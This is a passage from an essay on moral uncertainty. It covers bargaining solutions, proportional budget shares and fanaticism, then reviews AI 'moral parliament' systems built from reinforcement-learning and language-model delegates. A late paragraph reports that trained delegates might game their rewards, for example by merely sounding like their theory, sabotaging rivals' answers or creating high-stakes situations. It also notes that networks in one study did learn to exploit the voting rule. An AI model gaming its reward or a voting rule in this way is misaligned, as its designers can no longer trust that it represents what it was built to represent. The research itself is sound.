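So far the disagreement point has been (0, 0). The table shows how other disagreement points affect the charity budget, with the same credences, scores and formula.

| What happens without an agreement | Disagreement point | What the Nash rule selects | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst outcome | (0, 0) | B | 1.3 |
| A lottery picks A or C, with chances of 60 and 40 per cent | (60, 40) | 94% B, 6% A | 1.05 |
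| An existing programme that mainly helps people continues | (75, 10) | 59% A, 41% B | 1.05 |
| Nobody spends the money | (0, −50) | 54% B, 46% A | 1.05 |
| T1's majority wins a vote | (100, 0) | A | – |
| Each theory gets its worst outcome, with D on the menu | (−200, 0) | C | 2 |

The designer can therefore get any of the three original options by choosing the disagreement point. A theory does well if it would lose little from a failure to agree. If the disagreement point is the existing programme, T1 already has 75 points and needs a good offer to give up any of them.

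Leaving the money unspent if there is no agreement puts T2 at a disadvantage, even though it sounds neutral. T2 gives weight to people as well as animals, so under T2 the clinics score higher than doing nothing. If the farm-animal programme does three times as much good as the clinics, doing nothing scores 50 points below the clinics. T1 gives weight only to people, so under T1 doing nothing scores the same as helping farm animals. T2 therefore has more to lose from failing to agree because it gives weight to more beings, and this increases T1's share.

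The last row shows that the bargaining rule is open to the same manipulation as normalization. Option D, the plan to close hospitals, again moves the whole budget to farm animals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the worst outcomes only from options that are not Pareto-dominated, which removes D. But the variant of D that scored 101 on T2 is not Pareto-dominated, so it would remain in the calculation and have the same effect.

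When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what will happen if they fail to agree. A union can strike, and a buyer can go to another shop. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that no such fact exists for moral theories, which bargain only metaphorically. They find no choice of disagreement point uniquely compelling, and propose selecting one that makes the rule as a whole give satisfactory answers. This is a reasonable way to build a philosophical theory, but it doesn't help people who disagree about which answers are satisfactory. A believer in T1 will find the rows of the table that favour clinics more satisfactory, and a believer in T2 will prefer the others. Their disagreement has been relocated, in the strict sense, to the choice of disagreement point, and the bargaining formula can't settle it.

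If the credences represent a population, the existing programme has the advantage that it may be what people would get without an agreement. But someone who thinks current policy neglects animals will object to a starting point that reflects the neglect. Greaves uses the lottery, which has a better claim to even-handedness because it gives both theories a chance in proportion to their credence.

Even the lottery favours some theories over others. Lloyd considers a donor with a credence of 0.6 in a theory that prioritises global health and 0.4 in one that prioritises future generations. The health theory is cautious about risk, so by its standards spending 36 per cent of the money on health for certain is as good as a 60 per cent chance of spending it all on health. Because the lottery has a low value under this theory, the theory's bargaining position is weaker, and the Nash rule gives health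 only about half the money. Caution can be part of a theory's moral content, as it is for the highly risk-averse Kantian in Rethink Priorities' tool. Someone who holds such a theory has a reason from within that theory to reject the lottery as the starting point for bargaining.

### Whether better options can leave a theory worse off

Not everyone accepts Nash's fourth condition, that removing an unselected option makes no difference. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that the best outcome a party could hope for might reasonably affect the bargain. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule in 1975 that allows this by giving every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. With unequal credences, one natural adjustment is to make the fractions proportional to the credences.

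From the disagreement point (0, 0), the adjusted rule selects the mixed programme with 91 per cent probability and clinics with 9 per cent. T1 gets 68 per cent of its maximum and T2 gets 45 per cent. If the farm-animal programme becomes unavailable and the disagreement point stays at (0, 0), T2's maximum falls from 100 to 50. The probability of clinics then rises to 46 per cent, even though the rule had given the farm-animal programme no chance. The Nash rule would still select the mixed programme.

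The Nash rule goes wrong in a different case. Suppose the clinics change their suppliers and become much better for animals, so that they score 48 on T2 instead of 0. For every score T1 might get, T2 can now score higher. Yet the Nash rule switches from the mixed programme to the clinics, and T2's score falls from 50 to 48. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's fourth condition with one called monotonicity, which rules out such a fall. Under the adjusted version of their rule, T2's score rises from about 45 to 56.

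Monotonicity has an obvious moral appeal when the parties are people, since a worker would have a fair complaint if her wage fell because her employer could now afford to pay her more. It is less clear that T2 can have such a complaint, since only the agent is choosing and its overall result may be better. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the argument about aspirations has roughly the same merit for theories as for people. Believers in T1 and T2 have no lasting reason to take opposite sides over which rule to use, because the Nash rule is better for T2 when the farm-animal programme disappears and the rival rule is better when the clinics improve.

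The choice between these rules also matters less than the choice of disagreement point, at least for the charity budget. When the disagreement point is (60, 40), both rules allocate between 92 and 97 per cent of the budget to the mixed programme and the rest to clinics, whether or not they give extra weight to the theory with more credence.

### Theories as owners of the budget

In the Moral Marketplace Theory of Kaczmarek and colleagues, each moral theory holds a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in it. The disagreement point is the outcome if the theories make no deal and the agent spends each share as the theory that holds it recommends. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original formula without exponents, so credence affects the bargain only through the size of each theory's share.

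In Kaczmarek and colleagues' first case, Jane is unsure whether to give her fortune to deworming pills for distant children or to local soup kitchens. The two theories have nothing to trade, so Jane splits the money in proportion to her credence in each. Under MEC, she would usually give everything to one cause. Kaczmarek and colleagues regard a proportional split as common sense and note that some large donors already divide billions of dollars roughly this way.

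A deal becomes possible in a case they call Procreation. Jane has a credence of 0.5 in total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and 0.5 in anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or bed nets against malaria. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to each, the two theories score the result as follows:

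- Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

If each theory spends its half on its favourite, f and c are both 0.5 and both theories score 0, because the two programmes cancel out. If everything goes to bed nets, both theories score 3, which is the Nash solution. This result depends partly on the equal credences. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the disagreement point is (2, −2), and the Nash solution gives about 12 per cent of the money to fertility treatment.

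The charity budget works in a similar way if each pound does as much good as the last. Without a deal, T1's 60 per cent of the budget goes to clinics and T2's 40 per cent goes to farm animals, so T1 scores 60 and T2 scores 40. Both theories score higher if money goes to the mixed programme, and the agreed split is about 97 per cent for that programme and the rest for clinics.

Kaczmarek and colleagues say that leaving out the exponents is unimportant for their purposes, but the omission brings back the individuation problem. If T1 splits into two versions that each own 30 per cent, the formula counts T1's gain twice. The clinics' share then rises from about 3 per cent to 9 per cent, even though the agent's beliefs about clinics and animals have not changed. The effect is small here, and using credences as exponents would remove it.

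The more important question is why a credence of 0.4 should entitle a theory to 40 per cent of the money. Lloyd, who developed an earlier version of the approach, argues by analogy with societies, where people deal with scarce resources by owning property and trading it. A morally uncertain person is similarly "pulled in several different directions" by theories that compete for the same resources. If each theory starts with its fair share, trade can make them all better off.

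The analogy supports the trading but not the starting shares. Under ideal conditions, trade can remove waste from any initial distribution of property, including a very unjust one. Lloyd needs a separate reason to think that shares in proportion to credence are fair, and he mainly offers the intuition that splitting the money is right. He acknowledges that similar intuitions can be mistaken. For example, investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their money in bonds, while those offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths in stocks. He replies that his intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection much better than his intuitions about empirical uncertainty. Greaves is less persuaded, because she thinks the wish to hedge is just as strong in ordinary empirical cases, where the Nash rule does not support it.

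Proportional ownership is therefore largely an assumption, though a more attractive one than most of the disagreement points in the table. A designer can explain it without first looking at which theory wins, and it doesn't change when someone adds a terrible option. It is easier to defend for a population than for the theories inside one agent's head, which have no claim to a share of the agent's resources. If a thousand citizens have equal claims to a public budget and 400 of them believe T2, those 400 have a plausible claim to direct 40 per cent of it.

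### Fanaticism and the power to do harm

Defenders of bargaining also claim that it resists fanaticism. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who is about to give to a malaria charity when she learns of another that supposedly saves people from hell by converting them to a religion. She thinks the religion is almost certainly false, but according to its teachings, a soul is worth astronomically more than a life. MEC may require her to fund the conversions, whereas the Moral Marketplace Theory gives the religion control of only a tiny part of her money.

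The size of the scale on which each theory measures value doesn't affect the result of the Nash rule. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.99 in T1, which favours funding clinics, and 0.01 in T2, which favours funding farm animals, and it can fund only one of them. If the point of no agreement is each theory's worst outcome, the rule gives farm animals a 1 per cent chance, however much is at stake according to T2.

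But an improbable theory can still dominate if a failure to agree would be disastrous for its rival. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the exact condition. In this example, with T2's disagreement score at 0, the rule funds farm animals for certain if T1's disagreement score is below −9,900. Almost any agreement would then be better than none by T1's standards. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the rule is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than MEC but not immune, and that it is unclear whether real cases would meet the condition.

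Under the Moral Marketplace Theory, limiting an improbable theory's share of the budget does not limit how much harm its spending can do. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.01 would spend its 1 per cent on a campaign against vaccines. According to T1, which has the other 0.99, each pound spent on the campaign does 300 times as much harm as a pound spent on clinics does good. T1's 99 per cent goes to clinics and does 99 points of good, but the campaign does 300 points of harm. The total is −201, which is worse than leaving the whole budget unspent, even though the agent is 99 per cent sure of T1.

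Real markets have laws about harm. Lloyd's example is a person who knows embarrassing facts about someone else and could sell them to a newspaper. The victim must pay for silence unless the law counts the sale as defamation. A moral marketplace needs similar laws before anyone trades, but the theories may disagree about which harms to forbid, since that is a moral question too.

### Choices that cannot be divided

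Ownership gives clear results for money, but many moral choices are all or nothing. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a runaway trolley will kill two people unless someone pushes a man called George in front of it. The agent has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that favours pushing him and 0.9 in one that forbids it. No division of resources can satisfy both theories.

They first suggest a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals its credence. The theories can make deals before the draw. This works well when a compromise is available. In another of their cases, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and the agent can block either shaft or neither. The table shows how two equally probable theories score the options. One theory counts all animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe.

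| Option | All animals count equally | Canaries count for less |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft, saving some of each | 16 | 8 |

A fair lottery between the theories' favourite options gives expected scores of 15 and 7.5. Both theories prefer blocking neither shaft to this lottery, so they agree on that and the lottery does not affect the outcome.

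George's case offers nothing to trade, so the agent pushes him with a probability of 10 per cent. One of the three co-authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to make the lottery imaginary, as Bostrom did, and choose the option it would most probably select. This keeps George safe, but it also means that a minority with nothing to trade always loses.

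A minority may do better by bargaining over several decisions together. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines someone with a credence of 0.4 in a theory on which eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong, and 0.6 in one that permits it. Eating 60 per cent of the usual amount of meat would be a poor compromise. Plant suggests that the permissive theory's representative could agree to give up meat altogether in return for more charity work. This deal is possible only if diet and charity are part of the same negotiation.

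### One bargain or several

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the case of Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices, to show how much this can matter. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each cell below gives the utilitarian score, then the common-sense score.

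| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The theories disagree about both decisions. If Jenny treats the decisions separately, neither offers a compromise, and under the Nash rule she tosses a coin each time. The expected score is then 0 on each theory, with a one in four chance that she kills someone and funds the homeless, which is a bad result on both theories. If she treats the two choices as one, each theory concedes the choice that is minor to it. She lets the two people die and funds the reduction of extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories.

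The joint decision is clearly better here, which suggests that bargains should cover as much as possible. But a bargain over everything would require a complete plan for the agent's life. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that any smaller bargain involves an arbitrary choice about which decisions to combine. They call this the problem of small worlds.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the agent's options are the plans it can decide on at the time, a principle they call decisionism. A person can easily decide on both of Jenny's choices together but cannot settle the rest of her life in one go, so decisionism gives the attractive answer in Jenny's case without requiring anyone to plan a whole life at once. It is less helpful to someone building an AI agent, because the designer partly determines how far ahead the agent can plan. Two agents with the same credences and theories could treat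 Jenny's choices differently because one could plan further ahead.

Lloyd would let theories make contracts about later decisions. In one of his examples, two equally probable theories have 100 units of money to spend now and another 100 later, and each gives the most weight to a different period. Both score 750 if they divide the money equally each time, but 1,100 if each controls all the spending in the period to which it gives the most weight.

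The agent may change its mind between the two periods of such a contract. Lloyd thinks it should then act as if it had always had its new credences. A theory could therefore make a concession in the first period and lose some of what it was promised in return because the agent came to doubt that theory. Anyone who can adjust an AI agent's credences between two decisions can also change the terms of the deal.

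In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC. One of their two main reasons was the problem of small worlds. The other was that, if each pound does equal good, the Nash rule treats splitting a budget 60–40 between two causes as no better than giving all of it to one of them, chosen by a lottery with the same odds. They doubted that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin. The abstract of their 2023 working paper still favoured MEC. The journal version, as quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, concludes that bargaining is not obviously superior to MEC, but "neither is it clearly inferior".

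The later verdict seems fairer, because some versions of maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) have the same problem with small worlds. If Jenny applies range normalization to each decision separately, her equal credences make both decisions ties, so MEC permits her to kill one person and fund the homeless.

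## Moral parliaments in AI systems

Kyle Bogosian argued in 2017 that machines should act under moral uncertainty, and he recommended maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) as the method. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) summarise two of his reasons in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*. The first is that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together. The second is that when people hold many theories, a machine that follows just one of them is probably following a false one.

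Bogosian's version of MEC merges the theories that assign comparable values to the options. For theories that only rank the options, it uses the Borda rule to turn the rankings into scores. It then puts all the scores on a common scale with variance normalization and adds them up. Bogosian suggested setting the credence in each theory to the share of philosophers who endorse it. He answered most of the questions a designer faces, but he gave no concrete algorithm and ran no experiments.

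### Agents that vote on every move

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) replaced the single reward with a separate one for each moral theory and gave each theory a vote on every action.

The guiding principle is proportional say, which means that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on how large the values it assigns are. Every theory gets the same voting budget and the same rule for converting it into votes, and the program multiplies each theory's votes by its credence. Making the budget itself proportional to credence can bring back the individuation problem. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of the budget. With credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty-based theory, the two can cast votes of about 0.77 and 0.63, so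 utilitarianism wins. If the duty-based theory splits into two versions with credences of 0.2 each, each version can cast about 0.45. Their combined vote is about 0.89, so the duty-based side wins.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested two systems, Nash voting and variance voting. Nash voting is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy, and differs from the Nash bargaining solution. Each theory has its own neural network, which learns how to use the theory's voting budget over an episode. Variance voting does not allow tactical voting. The program estimates the expected choiceworthiness of each move under each theory, applies variance normalization and adds up the results as MEC does.

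The test environments are small grids on which a runaway trolley heads towards 1 to 10 people. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the duty-based theory counts only harm the agent causes.

| Environment | The agent's choices | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Let the trolley hit X people, or divert it onto one | The theory with more credence wins, however large X is | Diverts more readily as X grows |
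| Double | Let it hit X people, divert it onto two, or push a large man in its way | Almost never diverts, although that is the compromise | Diverts when the credences are close |
| Guard | Do nothing, or lie to a guard and then push the man | Rarely lies without going on to push | Rarely lies without going on to push |
| Doomsday | As in the classic case, plus a button that harms a great many people | Ignores the button | Never presses the button, but diverts less often because it exists |

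Nash voting fails in the first two cases because the networks vote tactically. If an episode contains only one decision, a network gains nothing by saving its budget, so it spends everything on its favourite option. In the charity example, T1's network would do this for the clinics, and T2's could not stop it. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems in each episode, the networks began to save votes for higher stakes. The networks also compromised occasionally if they had trained without information about which theory they were facing. Bostrom's delegates also bargain because they lack information, although in their case the designer has given them a false belief.

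The guard problem exposed a different fault in an earlier version of variance voting. The agent often lied to the guard and then left the man alone, which is worse than doing nothing under the duty-based theory and no better under the utilitarian one. Standard training had led the utilitarian network to vote for the lie as if it would also control the next move, but it was outvoted on that move. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by training each network on what the whole agent would do next.

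Variance voting responds to the stakes because it averages the variance over the situations that the agent meets in training. It is therefore a broad method of normalization, and the designer's choice of situations helps to set the exchange rate between theories. In a simplified version of the classic problem, with one choice per episode and equal credence in the two theories, the agent diverts the trolley when X is above about 6 if X ranges evenly from 1 to 10 in training. If X ranges up to 100, the utilitarian scores are more spread out, so each life counts for less, and the agent diverts only when X is above about 58. Adding the doomsday button has a similar effect. With ten people on the track and the original range, the button raises the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent diverts from 0.37 to 0.78.

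Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments were small. Each variant was trained only once, and Nash voting never stabilized when the double problem was repeated within an episode. They do not favor either system, and suggest that the right choice may depend on the theories and the agent's task. But the faults philosophers had identified in these rules in theory also appeared in their trained agents.

### How extreme a theory has to be before the agent ignores it

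Szabo and colleagues define one of those faults, fanaticism, precisely. A rule is fanatical at level k if, whatever theories the agent already has, someone could add others with a total credence of at most k that would alone determine the ranking of the options. They prove that MEC is fanatical at every level above zero. Besides the median rule, they propose a trimmed mean. For each option, the agent drops the highest and lowest scores, up to a total credence of k at each end, and adds up the rest. This protects against theories only if their total credence is at most k.

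Someone has to choose k. Suppose the theory that absolutely forbids medicines tested on animals, which has a credence of 0.1, gives the clinics and the mixed programme a score of minus one million each. If k is 0.1, the agent drops those scores and funds the clinics. If k is 0.09, the theory stays in the sum and all the money goes to farm animals. Szabo and colleagues leave open what counts as a low credence and expect some moderate k to work best. People who believe in absolute prohibitions have a reason to want a lower k than people who think such prohibitions are a mistake, so their ethical disagreement becomes a disagreement about k.

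### Language models as delegates

Takeshita and colleagues implemented Bogosian's plan with three copies of a language model. They trained each copy on a different part of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements by crowdworkers, to represent utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics. In a survey of philosophers, support for the three families was 32, 31 and 37 per cent, so they gave the models equal weight. Bogosian had wanted to measure the spread of each theory's scores across a representative set of actions. Takeshita and colleagues found it too hard to choose such a set and used only the options under consideration, so the result depends on which options are included.

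The combined model matched commonsense judgements in 82.3 per cent of cases, compared with 71.5 to 77.1 per cent for the separate models. In a second test, three doctoral students in philosophy accepted its answers for 14 of 16 pairs of actions. They accepted 13 of 16 from Delphi, a model that other researchers had trained directly on commonsense morality. All three students thought neither system would help an expert, because neither gave reasons.

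This is only modest evidence for aggregation, because three imperfect classifiers often do better together than separately, whatever they are classifying. The commonsense questions also left out controversial topics, which are the ones that need a parliament. Part of the case for using ethical theories was that common sense may be wrong, which makes agreement with it an awkward measure of success. Takeshita and colleagues accept that the theory models should not match common sense perfectly.

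*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) describes a system much closer to Bostrom's assembly. Each delegate consists of a generator that writes an answer, a modifier that edits the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator that scores answers from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, people stranded on an island must share limited food. The utilitarian delegate proposes giving more to those more useful to the group. The virtue ethicist changes this to what each person needs to stay productive and asks people to donate any extra, and the duty-based delegate makes the donation an obligation.

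The system then applies MEC to scores from 0 to 1, selecting the edited answer with the highest credence-weighted score, although the delegates are supposed to believe that a lottery weighted by votes will decide. Bargaining happens only in the editing step, which Ouwerx and colleagues did not build. In that step, a modifier would earn reward both for serving its own theory and for scoring well with the other evaluators.

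The test covered only the evaluators. After seeing 40 answers that people had scored for each theory, the chatbots Claude, Bard and ChatGPT scored 20 more, with total squared errors of 2.98, 3.39 and 3.78. When the same chatbots saw no examples and gave only one score for all three theories, their errors were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6. The average reduction in error was 57.3 per cent. But the comparison chatbots had no examples to learn from, and a single score cannot match three different ones, so the test provides little evidence about whether a parliament makes better decisions.

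In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) used language-model delegates to train another agent. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played five delegates, one each for consequentialist, duty-based, virtue, care and social justice ethics. Each delegate rated the possible actions, and a formula turned the ratings into the agent's reward.

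The formula comes from engineering, where it merges readings from several sensors and gives less weight to a sensor that conflicts with the rest. That makes sense when the sensor is a broken thermometer, but in ethics it means that a theory can lose influence because it conflicts with the others. If four delegates favoured clinics and one favoured farm animals, the fifth could count for less than its share because it was alone. A designer could change that by adding a second delegate for animals.

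One test was a driving game in which the agent had to avoid other cars, change lanes rarely and rescue grandmothers trapped in traffic. An agent trained on simulated human feedback rescued about 10 grandmothers and had about 4 collisions. The agent trained by the five delegates rescued more and, according to Dubey and colleagues, balanced the goals better. Both agents crashed more often than one trained only to drive. In the other test, a robot had to fetch milk and comfort crying babies on the way without waking sleeping ones. A hand-written reward worked best in this test. Replacing the formula with a majority vote, an average or the highest rating changed the results in both tests.

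However, Dubey and colleagues decided in advance what counted as good behaviour. The tests show how well five delegates can recover the designers' moral answer, and hardly anyone disputes that a robot should avoid waking babies. A version of the charity budget would be a harder test because it has no agreed answer.

### When the delegates talk to each other

A language model can argue as well as score, so a parliament of language models could actually deliberate. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) shows how much the outcome of such a discussion depends on its format. The agents represented stakeholders, not moral theories, and three took part in each debate. The study tried four formats:

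- With a fixed list of actions and three rounds of debate, 6 per cent of debates ended in full agreement.
- When the agents could propose new actions and a moderator could suggest a synthesis, this rose to 9 per cent.
- When the agents saw the synthesis and could respond, none rejected it outright, but full agreement fell to zero because each wanted a different change.
- When the moderator combined those changes into one proposal and allowed only a yes or no, 78 of 82 debates, or 95 per cent, ended in full agreement.

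The last format may have produced a real compromise, since the proposal dealt with nearly all the changes the agents had requested. But whoever writes the final proposal has a lot of power if the others can only accept or reject it. A moderator who always offered the mixed charity programme might get unanimous support for it, while another could get unanimous support for a slightly different programme.

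The instructions also determine the agents' goal. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) includes a prompt that tells two agents to put the correct verdict first and not to change their minds just to reach consensus, which Robinson would call an epistemic procedure. The modifiers in Ouwerx and colleagues' design earn reward for answers that others accept, which is closer to a compromise. A line in a prompt or a reward function can therefore settle whether the agents seek the correct answer or a compromise, a question that Robinson thought had no general answer.

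In most of these designs, one model plays every delegate, so the delegates may share its faults. Dubey and colleagues' model sometimes produced reasoning that a sleeping baby was to the right and that waking it would be wrong, then moved right anyway to get closer to the milk, even when moving up would have brought it just as close. Five delegates that share this fault do not provide five independent opinions. The prompts still made the delegates behave differently. In the driving game, the consequentialist delegate stayed in its lane more and rescued fewer grandmothers than the others.

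*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) describes another problem, the "utilitarian boost", in which identical models become more willing to endorse breaking a moral rule when they discuss a dilemma as a group. Those models were not representing different moral theories. But if delegates shifted in the same way during discussion, a parliament could lean towards utilitarianism before the vote, whatever credences the theories had. Using a different model for each delegate would make shared faults less likely, but the theory represented by the most persuasive model might then have an advantage.

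### Who writes the delegates

Each delegate also has to represent its theory correctly, and somebody has to decide what counts as correct. *Silent Arbitration* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting instructions, includes a short prompt for a "strict Kantian deontologist". The table compares that prompt with three other ways of building a duty-based delegate.

| Source | What defines the duty-based view |
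|---|---|
| Ecoffet and Lehman | In the double trolley problem, a score of −4 for pushing the man, −1 for diverting the trolley and 0 for doing nothing |
| Takeshita and colleagues | A model's estimate of whether an act is permissible, learned from crowdworkers |
| Ouwerx and colleagues | Scores that people chose for 40 sample answers |
| *Silent Arbitration* | A written instruction that lying, breaking promises and sacrificing innocent people are wrong whatever the consequences |

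These delegates would not always agree. The first accepts any harm it did not cause, while the last refuses to lie even to save a life. Neither is much like the Kantian in Rethink Priorities' tool, which favors equity and avoids risk. A credence of 0.3 in "Kantianism" therefore does little to determine how an agent will behave until someone has written the delegate.

The same problem affects utilitarianism and bears directly on the dispute between T1 and T2. In one of Ouwerx and colleagues' examples, the answer that humans may ethically eat meat scores 0.7 out of 1 for agreement with utilitarianism. Many utilitarians would object because of how much farm animals suffer. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge a similar flaw in their utilitarian data. Their crowdworkers judged how good a situation was for the person in it, whereas utilitarianism counts every sentient being. A believer in T2 could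 accept the seats, the scale and the voting rule and still lose the argument over animals because of how someone else wrote the utilitarian delegate. This is relocation in the strict sense, and it is hard to notice because it happens in the training data.

Even careful scorers can be inconsistent. Three of the 40 examples approve of lying to prevent harm, but they score 0, 0.2 and 0.3 on the duty-based theory. Much smaller differences can decide a close vote, as with T1's score for the mixed programme in the charity example.

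*Simulating Ethics* (2025) uses a system called ADEPT, in which panels of language models debate medical dilemmas, and varies which views are on the panel. A blog post about ADEPT from the Uehiro Oxford Institute warns that the choice of personas "drives everything" and asks who decides whether a persona is representative. The post suggests peer review, which could catch a Kantian persona that approves of lying, but reviewers who disagreed about animals would probably also disagree about what a good utilitarian delegate should say.

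A trained delegate may also learn to satisfy its reward without representing its theory. *MoralReason* (2025) trains a language model on one moral framework at a time and rewards it partly for using that framework's characteristic language. A model could earn this part of the reward by sounding like a Kantian. Ouwerx and colleagues worry that a modifier might abandon its theory to please the other evaluators, or use its edit to attack the answer it was supposed to improve. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a network might create high-stakes situations to make its rivals use up their votes. None of these researchers tested for such behaviour, but the tactical voting in Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments shows that learned delegates can exploit a voting rule.

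### Rules that the delegates do not control

Some systems combine moral theories without giving them votes. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), the designer ranks the theories, with ties allowed, and a theory's rank determines its influence, as credence does in a parliament. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) tests agents that have an assigned task but can also rescue victims they come across. The purely utilitarian agent broke the rule against entering hazardous areas more than any other agent and completed its assigned task least often. An agent that combined utilitarian reasoning with the rule never broke it and still rescued more victims than the purely utilitarian agent. The rule worked as a veto and seems to have had no downside in this environment. A veto would be harder to accept in the charity example, where ruling out the clinics would leave T1 with at most 65 of its 100 points.

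Parliaments also have settings that no delegate votes on. Dubey and colleagues' training penalises the agent for moving away from its original behaviour, and the designer chooses the size of the penalty. A large enough penalty would make the agent ignore all five delegates. Ecoffet and Lehman trained their networks under many credences so that a designer could later change the credences without retraining. This is useful if the designer learns something about ethics, but it also lets an operator change the agent's priorities by editing a number.

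Szabo and Modgil would let credences change with the situation, because a theory may be more reliable in some circumstances than in others. They show that the agent can then reject an option that every theory ranks highest. Suppose an agent does not know which of two equally likely situations it is in. It gives theory T1 a credence of 0.9 and theory T2 a credence of 0.1 in the first situation, and the reverse in the second. Under T1, a risky option scores 0 in the first situation and 10 in the second, and under T2 the scores are reversed. A safe option always scores 4. Each theory ranks the risky option higher, because it averages 5, but its average falls to 1 when the scores are weighted by the credences, so the agent chooses the safe option.

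Szabo and Modgil defend this kind of result as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the totals reverses once the data are broken down by circumstance. Here, each theory favours the risky option only because of the scores it gives in circumstances where it is unreliable. The defence is convincing if the agent is right about where each theory can be trusted, but if the agent is wrong, whoever set the credences has overruled a unanimous parliament.

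The published rules of two leading developers do not describe a parliament. In the constitution for its Claude models published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to remain uncertain between ethical views instead of adopting one fixed framework. The constitution gives no credences or formula for combining the views and, apart from a few absolute limits, mostly leaves the weighing to the model's judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's own rules above those of developers and users, but it does not include a method for weighing one moral theory against another. A model that relies on judgement still has to give some considerations more weight than others, and those weights come from its training and are harder to inspect than a table of credences.

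## Disagreement about the procedure and whether it ends

People can inspect a table of credences, but they can still ask why the designer chose that scale or that voting rule. One answer is to treat the choice of rule as another decision under uncertainty and give it to a second parliament. That parliament would also need a scale and a voting rule, and people could disagree about those.

This is the regress argument:

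1. People disagree about which metanormative rule an agent should follow.
2. To settle this by a procedure, they need a higher rule for choosing between metanormative rules.
3. People disagree about the higher rule too, and about every rule above it.

If all three premises are true, no procedure can settle the dispute unless people accept some rule without using a procedure to choose it. A single agent faces the same problem if it is unsure about the rules at every level.

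The second premise covers only disputes that people try to settle by a procedure. People can also persuade each other, as when MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord used Moulin's theorem to argue against every Condorcet method. The third premise is a factual claim and may be false in some cases, since two people who cannot agree on an exchange rate might agree to toss a coin. It also doesn't follow from the premises that people are as far apart at the higher levels as they were at the start.

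### Rules that select themselves

Suppose a designer is choosing between three rules for the charity budget. MEC with equal ranges selects the clinics, which score 100 on T1 and 0 on T2. The Nash bargaining rule with a disagreement point of (0, 0) selects the mixed programme, which scores 65 on T1 and 50 on T2. MEC with T2's scores doubled selects farm animals, which score 0 on T1 and 100 on T2. If the delegates care only about this decision, T1's delegates will rank the rules in that order and T2's will rank them in the opposite order. This is relocation in the strict sense, because each side ranks the rules exactly as it ranks the options they select.

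The designer might look for a rule that would select itself, since it seems odd to follow a rule that would select a different one. The table shows the result when each rule chooses among all three. Each cell gives the total for the rule at the top of the column, or the weighted product when the Nash rule is choosing.

| Rule used to choose | MEC, equal ranges | Nash from (0, 0) | MEC, T2 doubled | Selects |
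|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC, equal ranges | 60 | 59 | 40 | Itself |
| Nash from (0, 0) | 0 | 58.5 | 0 | Itself |
| MEC, T2 doubled | 60 | 79 | 80 | Itself |

All three rules pass, so the test does not help the designer choose between them. They pass because the list of rules gives the same pairs of scores as the list of options, and each rule depends only on those scores.

A rule can fail this test if the two lists differ. With option D, the plan to close hospitals, on the menu, T1's range is 300 and MEC with equal ranges funds farm animals. When this rule then chooses between itself, the Nash rule from (0, 0) and My Favourite Theory, both ranges are 100 again, because none of the three selects D. It selects My Favourite Theory, with 60 points to 59 for the Nash rule and 40 for itself. But if someone adds a fourth rule that always picks the worst option on T1, T1's range is 300 again and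 MEC with equal ranges selects itself. The test is not much use, because its result depends on whether an absurd rule is on the list.

Economists have studied stricter tests for voting rules. One is whether a rule would select itself if voters used it to choose among rules, ranking each rule by the outcome it would produce. Semih Koray's theorem of 2000 covers rules that treat all options alike and follow the voters when they are unanimous. With three or more options, such a rule selects itself against every possible list of rivals, whatever the voters prefer, only if it is a dictatorship. My Favourite Theory is a dictatorship as long as the credences stay the same, so this test favours the kind of rule that the parliament was meant to replace.

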